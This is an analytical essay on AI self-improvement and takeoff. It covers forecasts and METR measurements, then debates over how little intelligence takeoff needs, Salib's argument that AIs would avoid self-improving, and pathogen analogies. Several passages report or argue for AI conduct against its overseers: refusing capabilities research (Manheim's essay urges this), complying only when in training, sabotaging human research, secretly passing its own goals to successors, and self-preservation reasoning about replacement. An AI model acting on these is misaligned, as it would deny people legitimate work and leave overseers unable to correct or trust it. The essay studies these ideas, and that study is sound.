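Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he meant that an AI system would exist that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least among models well behind the frontier.

Clark's evidence is a long series of test results. On a test of reproducing published research from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On Anthropic's task of speeding up a small training program, Claude achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. AI was weaker at post-training small models, scoring 25% to 28% compared with 51% for versions trained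 by people. All of these tasks can be scored, so Clark's forecast relies on his view that such work is most of what AI research needs.

The forecast is about the automation threshold, so it could come true even if r were well below 1 and progress slowed afterwards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well placed to judge, but he also has an interest in people believing that its technology is about to become far more powerful.

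*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same route, in which AI gets good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole research cycle. They disagreed about what happens after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading labs.

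The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't come from a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Participants heard a definition of an intelligence explosion that combined accelerating progress with progress that no longer needs people, so their answers don't distinguish the feedback threshold from the automation threshold.

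Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, tests of public models will fall further behind the labs' best systems.

### Whether anyone would notice

A lab could find out whether it had reached the automation threshold by testing whether AI could build a successor alone. The feedback threshold is much harder to spot. In the earlier example, the software of two companies on either side of it differed by only about 10% after six months. METR spent eleven weeks inside a lab with unusually good access and could only narrow the speed-up to a factor of roughly 1.3 to 3.

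Even when a threshold is written into a company's policy, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold its own policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

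Part of the trouble is how companies describe an uncertain number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. A confidential version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. No measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if a rule depends on that difference, whoever words the report makes the decision.

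*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It describes the existing evidence as insufficient and notes that nearly all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes better indicators, including how researchers spend their time and what share of a lab's research budget goes to capital, such as computing, rather than people. The budget share would be especially useful for the feedback threshold, since gains in AI feed back more strongly when AI supplies more of the labour. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates its computing, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. But during METR's visit, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing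 between capabilities and safety.

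## How little intelligence self-improvement might need

METR's time horizon, *TasteVal* and the labs' own statistics all measure large general-purpose models. Anyone who watches only those models is assuming that self-improvement will begin with the most intelligent systems. It might begin much lower down, with a system that is good at improving AI and not much else. The argument for this has three premises:

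1. Improving AI is a narrow skill, and a program can check whether an attempt has worked.
2. A system with little insight can make up for it with speed, copies of itself and a great deal of search.
3. A process that starts as soon as it can will start at the lowest level of ability that is enough.

If all of them are true, the first AI to set off a takeoff might be unable to hold a conversation.

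### Between natural selection and von Neumann

Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at everything, would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that far less intelligence would be enough, and tried to work out how much.

At the low end he put natural selection, which can't plan and has no model of the world. It produced human intelligence anyway, so a very unintelligent process can design an intelligent mind. But it needed an enormous amount of search. By a simple estimate, between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms lived before humans appeared, and the number needed could be far higher if life on most planets never becomes intelligent. A million chips, each testing a billion designs a second, would take about 30 million years to test 10^30. Programs that imitate evolution use far fewer tries and have designed useful radio antennas, but in 2013 they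 were not close to designing a spider's brain.

He put the high end at an AI with the talents of John von Neumann, running in many copies and faster than von Neumann himself. If such an AI couldn't build a better one, people couldn't either.

Yudkowsky guessed that the true minimum was somewhere between natural selection and a human computer scientist. An AI at that level might have worse ideas than the scientist but many more of them, and it would waste far fewer tries than natural selection. It could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas *Homo erectus* could not plan its own next mutation.

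He admitted that this guess rested mostly on ignorance, and said it would be wrong if AI turned out to be like mice, which would do little better than chance at redesigning mice. In that case, AI would be almost useless for improving AI until it could do computer science, and people would have to get it to that point.

So far, AI has been more like the mice. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, it could discuss almost any subject, but the measured benefit of AI to programmers was about zero. AI began to speed up AI research only once it was good at human researchers' work.

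### Whether improving AI is a narrow skill

AIDE², the system that ran unattended for eight days, is the best evidence that narrow, checkable improvements can achieve a lot. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one AI agent in the system rewrites another's code. The rewritten agent then gets a fixed budget to work on tasks such as training a model to reach a target score, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the results improve on hidden data.

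AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. Those seven raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent the company's staff developed over two years. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. The final agent was also better at improving a weather-forecasting program, a task unlike any used to select it. Nobody had to understand why the changes worked, and Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of the final agent matter.

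This is weak evidence that *little intelligence* is enough, though. The agent proposing the rewrites ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a powerful general-purpose model, and the models themselves never changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that improving one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

Srikanth and colleagues also ran what they call an "ignition test" to see whether an improved agent was better at producing the next improvement. They put an improved agent in charge of the rewriting for three runs and the human-built agent in charge for another three. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but with so few runs this difference could easily be chance.

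Checking is also harder outside tasks like these. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the "Evaluation Problem" and says that self-improvement might stall or degenerate unless the supply of reliable feedback grows as fast as the AI does.

Judging whether a research question is worth asking probably takes broad understanding, and no automatic test can yet do it. A researcher has to know how a measurement can mislead, what the hardware can do and what people want from the finished model. *rTaste* (2026) notes that an agent without this judgement can run every experiment correctly and still waste its budget on experiments that teach it nothing. The history of automatic programming also suggests that breadth matters, since the best AI programmers turned out to be models trained on a huge range of human writing rather than systems trained only to program.

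Improving AI seems to require both narrow and broad skills. A narrow system could do the narrow work if people or other models supplied the judgement.

### Whether copies and search can replace insight

An essay on the forum LessWrong, written when AI could generate only tiny programs, argued that a program-writing system could be dangerous without general intelligence. Its example was a computer virus that rewrites itself. Whether such a system succeeds depends mainly on how often it receives a signal that it is making progress.

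Suppose the program it needs is 100 characters long, with 100 possible characters in each position.

| When the system learns whether it is right | Most tries it could need |
|---|---|
| After each character | 10,000 |
| After each pair of characters | 500,000 |
| Only when the whole program works | 10^200 |

Blind trial and error is enough if there is feedback on every character, but it would never finish with feedback only at the end. The essay warned that a virus might get plenty of partial feedback, and that every computer it infected could join the search for better versions. One reader replied that discovering a new flaw in a processor is much harder than writing a program that meets a simple description.

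AI research gives plenty of partial feedback, since a slightly better training method gets a slightly better score, but each check takes compute. About one in 14 of the rewrites that AIDE² proposed was worth keeping. A much weaker system might find a useful change only once in a million tries. If a check takes one second on one chip, that system needs 12 days of chip time for each improvement, which is no obstacle. If a check takes 40 chip-hours, it needs 40 million chip-hours, while a system that succeeds once in 14 tries needs 560. So search can replace insight where checks take little compute, but people and existing software have already searched those areas the most.

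Copies are also limited because they tend to think alike. *rTaste* had AI agents propose small, cheap experiments based on a recent paper, both as a single researcher and as a team. On average, the team's proposals were not measurably better than those of a single researcher using the same model. A thousand copies could still run a thousand experiments at once, but they might not choose better experiments than one copy would.

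### Whether it would start at the lowest level

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth. He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that role because we got there first. If intelligence rises slowly and civilisation follows quickly once it is possible, the first species to build one will be only just intelligent enough. By the same reasoning, the first AI to improve itself would be only just good enough to do so.

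This implies that the first system capable of self-improvement will be near the minimum intelligence required, but not that the minimum is low. The first plane to cross the Atlantic was probably only just good enough, but it still had to be a good plane.

Something other than intelligence may also be limiting progress. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, using a model in which the feedback threshold isn't at any particular level of intelligence. A mediocre system with plenty of chips and many easy improvements left could cross the threshold even when a more intelligent one doesn't.

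Yudkowsky suggested estimating the chance of a takeoff from the number of systems that haven't taken off. He counted a new system as a fresh try if it searches more than any earlier system that is as intelligent, and is more intelligent than any earlier system that has searched as much. He then applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After n failures, the rule gives the next try a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 20 failures, that is about 5%, and the chance of at least one success in the next 20 tries is 20/41, or about 49%.

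A long run of failures is therefore reassuring about the next system but much less so about the next few decades. The formula also assumes we know nothing about which systems are more likely to succeed, but by 2026 we know a little, since many of the systems that failed couldn't program.

Yudkowsky also considered what it would mean if many simple self-improving systems all got stuck at about the same point. That point might be a single hard step with easy progress beyond it, so he advised, with little confidence, worrying about the first system to get past it. Today's examples don't help much in testing this idea, because AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine both leave their language models unchanged, which is reason enough to expect them to level off.

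### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is wrong to picture takeoff as one system improving itself. In a debate that began in 2008, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he described an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to improve one another until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

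The nearest real example Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The team had many of the key ideas decades early, but Hanson argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of people who build and use them.

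Hanson compares minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, and which nobody could redesign from scratch with one brilliant theory. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of lots of little things, with a few bigger ones. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he compares the lone self-improving AI to "a super-villain comic book plot".

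Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never fed back strongly enough into the process that produced them. This was weak self-improvement in his sense, because the team's brains didn't change. He also expected AI designs to differ so much that they couldn't easily share improvements, which would let one pull ahead.

Hanson has done better on that last point, since the leading models of 2026 share much of their basic design and large companies build them from many small contributions. Hanson also said AI would need a vast amount of knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected a good design to need little data. But Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project in which people typed in facts by hand, whereas today's models got their knowledge by training on text. He also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong.

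Hanson's objection is strong against a narrow AI in somebody's basement, but much weaker against one inside a large lab, which already has the thousands of small insights and the people who produce them. Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast across the world economy, but doubted that one small project would get most of the benefit.

### A simple design that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a small project could change everything without needing self-improvement. He expects language models to stall and a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, to replace them.

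Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times. People used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He concludes that there is a fairly simple method of learning that AI researchers haven't discovered, and guesses that a human-level AI using it could train on something like a single gaming graphics card.

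Byrnes thinks that once such an AI did anything impressive, getting it far beyond human ability would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In his view, this would take two years at most and could happen within a single training run. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by forecasters, puts the work at millions of person-years.

AI might then speed up the last stage of its development by doing research on itself. Byrnes argues that the important part would be over by then, because the ability that made it excellent at AI research would make it excellent at everything else too. He therefore rejects the idea that improving AI is a narrow skill. But his scenario would give even less warning, because METR would have no gradual automation of research to measure and governments would have no giant data centre to inspect.

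The brain proves that an efficient design exists, but that design may not be simple, and researchers may not be close to finding it. Critics have pointed out that several quite different neural networks perform about as well as the transformer and none does much better, which may mean that most of the gains come from scale. They also doubt that a gaming graphics card could run such a design, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take thousands of times more memory than the card has.

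Some people object that somebody would have found such a design already. Byrnes answers that a problem can go unsolved for a long time even if its solution is short. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unresolved for more than a century when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. But he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money.

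### A system that can only train models

Suppose a lab builds a system that trains models better than any person can but is hopeless at everything else. Given data, a test and some chips, it returns the best model anyone could have trained with them. It can't hold a conversation, write a business plan or explain what a model is for.

This system could improve itself if the lab set it the task of training a new version and tested that version on how well it trains models. Testing a version takes a lot of compute because the version has to train some models first. If every version gets ten trial tasks of 40 chip-hours each, 100 versions need 40,000 chip-hours, which a lab with 1,000 chips could supply in 40 hours. At the success rate of AIDE²'s best run, that would produce about seven improvements. Whether they led to an explosion would depend on how quickly further improvements became harder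 to find.

A narrow system could also produce a broadly capable successor. Just as programmers have written chess programs that easily beat them, this system could train a model that plans and negotiates if someone gave it suitable data and a test. But it couldn't tell whether the test measured the right thing. If the test rewarded answers that merely sounded right, the system would produce an extremely persuasive model without detecting the problem.

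Such a system couldn't buy chips, hide from its operators or talk anyone out of switching it off. When a test stopped being useful, it couldn't think of a better one. It could set off very fast progress in training, but it couldn't take power. Taking power would require people to use it to build something more general, and they might do so without understanding what they had built.

### Whether taking power is easier

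An AI might be able to take power before it could improve itself. KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, argues that an AI that wants to become more intelligent without changing its goals must understand those goals well enough to pass them on to its successor, which is a hard problem. An AI that could solve it might already be capable of taking over, in which case it wouldn't need self-improvement to become dangerous.

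One reply is that companies would use an AI to improve AI as soon as it was good enough, even if it could take over before it could build a stronger AI that shared its values. Another is that not every AI will care whether its successor shares its goals. If 99 agents out of 100 refuse to build a successor that might not, the hundredth will build it. An agent asked to speed up a piece of code will normally do it without wondering whether the code will help to train a rival.

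These replies argue convincingly that a system could improve AI long before it could take power. The system that can only train models has no goals to protect, and people would help it, whereas they would try to stop an AI from taking power. The difficulty KvmanThinking describes is real only for an AI that cares what its successor wants.

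## Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself

Most writers on takeoff assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. The usual reason, which Yudkowsky and Soares give in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the supplement to their book, is that you can probably get more of whatever you want by being smarter. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this overlooks a consequence of the standard case for worrying about AI. If people can't be sure that a more capable AI will share their goals, an AI can't be sure that it will share its own, so it has a reason not to build one.

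### Salib's three claims

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) takes three premises from that standard case:

- Any level of ability can go with any goal.
- Some things, such as resources and staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so capable AIs will tend to pursue them.
- Alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its maker intended, is hard.

None of these requires the maker to be human. Salib uses them to defend three claims:

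1. An AI that can improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including an improved version of itself.
2. AIs that recognise this danger are more likely to arise than AIs that don't.
3. AIs that want to avoid self-improvement could cooperate to resist it.

He concludes that self-improvement is somewhat unlikely even once it becomes possible. Words such as "fear" are shorthand, since the argument requires only that the AI act as if it had goals and could plan for them.

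Salib illustrates the first claim with an AI that makes paper clips. It builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the computers that the first one runs on. Giving the successor the same goal would not protect the first AI if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, because the two would compete for steel and the successor is stronger. Exact copies would compete for the same reason.

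The first AI could instead retrain itself, or train a successor on the same score. Salib thinks this fails too, because what a system learns to pursue can differ from what its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a simple game in which each chest needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to care about bending metal. A successor trained on the same score might discover casting and come to care about that instead. The first AI would count this as a failure, however many paper clips the successor made.

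To keep an improved version of itself from having different goals, an AI would have to find its own goals among billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read. Human researchers face the same problem when they try to control an AI's goals, so Salib judges the two tasks about equally hard.

The AI does have one advantage over people, who must first work out what they want: it starts from a working system that already has its goals. Readers of *if alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, a short post making the same argument, disagreed about how much this helps. One thought an AI could improve only the parts of itself that don't affect its values. Another asked how it could identify those parts without knowing where its values were.

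### Which ability comes first

For the second claim, Salib looks at the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, foreseeing the danger, and aligning a successor.

| Order | What the AI does | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, foresee, align | Improves itself until it sees the danger, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, foresee | Improves itself without pausing | High |
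| Foresee, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Foresee, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to become able first to foresee the danger of improving themselves, then to make the improvements, and last to align the improved system, because he thinks each ability is harder than the one before. To foresee the danger, an AI must know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must know all that and a great deal of machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder because most ways of building a more capable AI don't produce an aligned one. Among people, almost anyone can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain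 the danger while it was still poor at research.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI is roughly as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he says there are no guarantees, because an AI slightly more intelligent than people might solve it sooner. The AI could then resume improving itself in pursuit of its own goals.

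Salib also considers what would follow if his ranking were wrong. If alignment were easier than improving AI, an AI could safely improve itself right away. But people can already improve AI, so they would probably be about to solve alignment too. If alignment were even easier than foreseeing the danger, it would have to happen without anyone trying, perhaps because all capable minds discover the same moral truths. That would be safe if those truths matched human values. If improving AI were easier than foreseeing the danger, Salib rates the risk as moderate or high. He thinks this case is unlikely because he regards foresight as part of what self-improvement requires.

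### When an AI can improve but can't foresee

A premature takeoff requires an AI to become able to improve AI before it can foresee the result. Salib thinks this order is unlikely, but his argument is the weakest part of the paper. He says that an agent with no awareness of goals "knows of no dimension along which to improve itself". But people can tell it what to improve. The agent that rewrote AIDE²'s code was trying to raise a score, and it didn't need to consider what the rewritten agent would want. An AI that could only train models would be in the same position, however good it became at training them. So there is a range of ability in which a system can improve AI but can't foresee the result.

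Salib accepts that such systems are possible but sets them aside. He says blind selection produces improvements less reliably than research does. He calls narrow tools that people use to improve AI a serious danger, but says they aren't *self*-improving in his sense.

In the interview, Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss a more ordinary case. In 2024 the labs were short of training text, and one proposed solution was to have models such as GPT-4 write it for the next generation. Salib remarks that a system might help with self-improvement in this way without being an elite computer scientist. This is hard to reconcile with his ranking, because a model can write useful training text without any information about what the text is for.

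The width of the range depends on what counts as foresight. If foresight only means being able to state the general argument, the range is probably empty for language models, because they could state it before they were much use in AI research.

An AI would find it harder to recognise that its current task will help build a successor, because it may not be able to tell what a small piece of a research project is for.

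Judging whether a particular change would give the successor different goals is even harder, because it is a large part of the alignment problem. By that standard, both the people who run the labs and every AI that can do useful AI research are in the range today.

An AI that understood only the general argument could still avoid the risk by refusing all AI research, but it would have to act on the argument as well as understand it. Models that can explain the danger clearly still help with this research, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

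The size of each improvement also affects how much the range matters. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, a system can improve AI once it reaches 60 points and foresees the danger once it reaches 80. If the first system is at 60 and each generation adds five points, the fourth successor is the first that might stop. If each generation adds 30 points, the first successor is at 90. It foresees the danger, but it wants to protect its own goals, which may differ from those of the system that built it.

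This example assumes, as Salib does, that foresight comes with general ability. The range may have no upper end for a narrow system, because such a system can get better at training models without gaining any understanding of goals.

### When people order the improvement

An AI that foresees the danger can hold back only if it can refuse the work. David Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay written largely for near-future AI systems, urges them to refuse work that would make AI more capable. Manheim points out that today's models are building their replacements rather than improving themselves. An AI able to direct its own research would need enough strategic awareness to see this. But Manheim concedes that companies could punish a model for refusing, or keep trying until they had one that complied.

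One reader asked whether companies could train the refusals away. One answer in Manheim's thread is that this may be difficult if a model can tell training from real work, because it may learn to comply only in training. Another reader worried that methods for stopping an AI from deliberately doing poor work could let an irresponsible company force a model to do research it had good reason to refuse.

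Some of Manheim's readers had seen AIs refuse to advance AI in tabletop exercises, where people act out a future crisis and some of them play the AIs. In one exercise, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with their makers', and they declined to start a takeoff because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another, an American AI wouldn't make AI more capable until people it trusted were in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. These exercises show that the argument comes naturally to people who imagine themselves as the AI, but they are weak evidence about what a trained model would do.

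Restraint might not be safe for people either. Salib's third claim is that AIs could cooperate better than rival companies and countries, because only a few might be capable of self-improvement, they might be able to inspect one another's code, and exact copies could predict one another's decisions. They might then stop people from improving AI too, by corrupting data, planting bugs or damaging hardware. Salib suggests that this could save people from building something that destroys them. But AIs that could sabotage research without anyone stopping them would already be out of human control.

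An AI ordered to build its successor could also do the work while quietly trying to pass on its own goals, and its employers would see only that it was cooperating.

### Improvements that leave the goals alone

On the Alignment Forum, several commenters on a shorter version of Salib's paper objected that many improvements don't threaten an AI's goals. It could move to faster processors, add memory or connect itself to a search engine, much as people use medication or practise reasoning techniques. It could train narrow AIs as tools, or make temporary copies of itself that couldn't make further copies. These steps might make it intelligent enough to prove that deeper changes were safe.

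In a reply, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk. He suggested using "self-improvement" to mean changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He thought the safer kinds were less likely to transform what an AI can do, and that people worry less about them. His paper adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get faster hardware, that people could notice the construction, and that running much faster might itself change the AI's priorities.

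This reply defends the argument by narrowing its conclusion. An AI that allowed itself only the safest improvements could still make itself cheaper to run. That wouldn't change its goals, but the extra AI labour this made affordable could speed up research enormously if AI could already do nearly all research tasks.

Another commenter proposed that the AI change itself in small steps, check its values after each one, and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that the changed AI wouldn't want to go back, because it would want to protect its new goals. This is a good answer if the AI modifies itself directly. If it instead modified a copy and could shut that copy down, it would have the same problem that labs have with a new model, which might behave well only until someone releases it.

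One of Manheim's readers guessed that an AI as good at research as the best people would find ways to improve without losing too much of its character, perhaps by choosing its own training material. The method that produced the AI evidently works for building minds like it, and the AI can run that method again with small variations. Nobody has tested this guess, but it is a reason to doubt that the AI's task is as hard as the human one.

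### AIs that would go ahead anyway

Salib's argument often depends on whether an AI can *guarantee* that its successor will share its goals. That is a very high standard, since an agent that accepted no risk could never act. A sensible agent would compare the risk of creating a successor with what would happen if it didn't create one.

Suppose an AI expects its company to replace it within a year, and gives the replacement a 5% chance of sharing its goals. If it can build a successor with a 30% chance of sharing them, it should do so, unless waiting would give it a better chance of achieving its goals, such as 60%. The AIs with the least secure futures therefore have the most reason to risk building a successor.

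Competition also gives an AI a reason to improve itself, since it might expect another company's AI to go ahead even if it holds back. Training may also favour AIs that believe convenient things, such as that their current methods will align their successors. One of Manheim's readers replied that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AIs would be more certain. Salib suggests that there may be two stable outcomes, one where everyone builds more capable AI and one where nobody does. Even if every AI saw the danger clearly, they would need to trust each other to reach the second outcome.

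Another objection is that a simple goal is easier to pass on than a complicated one. If so, an AI with humanlike values would hold back from improving itself while an AI built to make paper clips went ahead, which would be the worst combination. Salib's example partly answers this objection, since two systems trained on the same simple score still learned different goals. The objection would be stronger for an AI whose goal was written in code that it could copy and check.

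Some AIs might not mind what happens to them, but that alone doesn't defeat the argument, because Salib allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that shared its goals perfectly. The argument does fail for an AI that values intelligence for its own sake, because it would build a more capable successor even if it expected that successor to destroy it.

The argument that an AI would hold back from improving itself also fails for an AI with no lasting goals, such as an agent that pursues only its current task. AIs that do hold back will have no successors of their own, so later systems will come mostly from the ones that went ahead.

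## How simple pathogens defeat complex hosts

A virus has no goals or foresight, but it can kill an animal that has both. This is why people sometimes compare pathogens to evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation. Pathogens defeat far more complex hosts only under certain conditions, and they rarely wipe them out.

### Why a few genes can be enough

The rabies virus has five genes, and a dog has about 20,000. The virus needs so few because it redirects machinery that the dog's cells already have running. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) points out that viruses depend completely on their hosts for energy and for making proteins.

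Some viruses defeat bacteria with a single strand of RNA, a chain molecule that can carry genes as DNA does. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, the virus injects this strand into a cell about a million times its size that already contains about 10,000 other RNA molecules. One of the viral genes contains instructions for an enzyme that copies RNA. The cell builds the enzyme, which then copies only the virus's RNA.

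Viruses and bacteria also have short generations, and they mutate often. If a virus reproduces every eight hours and its host once a year, the virus goes through more than a thousand generations for each of the host's. Animals would have little chance of keeping up if their bodies couldn't adapt within a lifetime. But *State of the art and challenges in sequence based T-cell epitope prediction* (Lundegaard, Hoof and colleagues, 2010) notes that the immune system is made of genetically varied cells, which can evolve inside the body during an infection.

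The virus also has an easier job. It only has to get itself copied and reach the next host, and killing the host is usually a side effect of this. An animal, by contrast, has to find food, avoid predators, reproduce and defend itself against every pathogen it meets.

McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) say in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* that simplicity also leaves viruses and bacteria with weaknesses that an immune system can attack. Fungi are harder to fight because their cells work much more like an animal's own, and the most destructive wildlife pathogen on record is a fungus with thousands of genes.

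### Spiegelman's experiment

A virus's genes mainly help it infect hosts. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman tested what happens to viral RNA when it no longer has to infect anything and only has to multiply quickly.

Researchers put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with the raw materials for making RNA and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube with more enzyme and raw materials. They made 74 of these transfers, cutting the time between them from 20 minutes to five, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

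After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the ninth, none of the full-length RNA was left. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its original length and the enzyme was making copies 15 times as fast. Most of this gain came from the shorter length. Each copy needed only 17% as much RNA, and the enzyme assembled RNA 2.6 times as fast as before (2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15).

People often retell this experiment with the wrong lengths. *Viruses and Evolution*, for example, reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 units to 218, which would leave only 5% of it. Mills and colleagues estimated the final molecule's weight rather than counting its units. The National Library of Medicine lists one of the shortened variants at 470 units, down from 3,300, which is much closer to their result.

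*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA didn't copy itself, because the researchers supplied the enzyme that copied it. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* adds that the final molecule had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the part that the enzyme recognises. Without that part it couldn't have been copied, and the enzyme can't complete copies of random fragments of the viral RNA.

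So selection for fast copying produced a short RNA that was harmless to bacteria but might have been harmful to the original virus. The RNA bound very strongly to the copying enzyme, and Mills and colleagues suggested using such molecules to interfere with the virus, which would in effect make them its parasites.

### Parasites in computer programs

Something similar happens among computer programs that copy one another. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) uses a simulation called Stringmol, in which short programs attach to their neighbours and copy them, with occasional errors. Programs are rewarded only for being copied.

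Almost at once, errors produced short programs that had lost the ability to copy others but could still attach to a copier. These parasites spread quickly because their shorter length made them faster to copy. In 12 of the 20 runs, they displaced the copiers, and the whole population died out because nothing was left to copy the parasites.

The other eight runs lasted because the programs lived on a grid and could reach only their neighbours. Copiers spread into empty space while the parasites followed. In earlier versions, where any program could meet any other, parasites could destroy everything at any time.

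The surviving copiers evolved defences, one of which was to slow down by overwriting their own code with identical code before copying a partner. Suppose copying takes one step per instruction, and a copier has 60 instructions and a parasite 20. The parasite is then copied three times as fast as the copier. If the copier first takes 60 steps to overwrite itself, the totals are 120 steps for a copier and 80 for a parasite, so the parasite is copied only 1.5 times as fast.

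The copiers also evolved a kind of password. A copier passed control to its partner's code and began copying only if that code passed control back. This shut out the existing parasites, but new ones kept arising from mutated copiers and inheriting the password, so the protection didn't last. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues studied most closely, the copiers added further checks until only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasites. With parasites this rare, the checks' drawbacks outweighed their benefits, so the copiers lost them and the parasites came back.

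Berezovskaya and colleagues worked out when a defence is good enough in a simple model without a grid. The parasite copies q times as fast as the host. A defence of strength e divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + e, but it also divides the host's by 1 + αe, where α is the cost of the defence. If both die off at the same rate, the host can hold out only when:

q < (1 + e) / (1 + αe)

With no defence, the right-hand side is 1, so a parasite destroys both itself and its host whenever it copies faster than the host. If a defence divides the parasite's rate by 6 and the host's by only 1.2, the host can withstand a parasite that copies up to five times as fast.

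In this model, either the parasite dies out or everything does. The host and parasite could coexist stably only after Berezovskaya and colleagues changed the model so that the parasite got its resources from the host, as real viruses do, instead of competing with it for the same outside supply.

### How parasites can make hosts more complex

Parasites can also push their hosts to become more complex, as Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) found in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. They used Avida, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and get the resources to do so by performing logic functions. The functions range from the simplest, which takes one basic operation, to the hardest, which takes five. Even the shortest program for the hardest function needs nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely.

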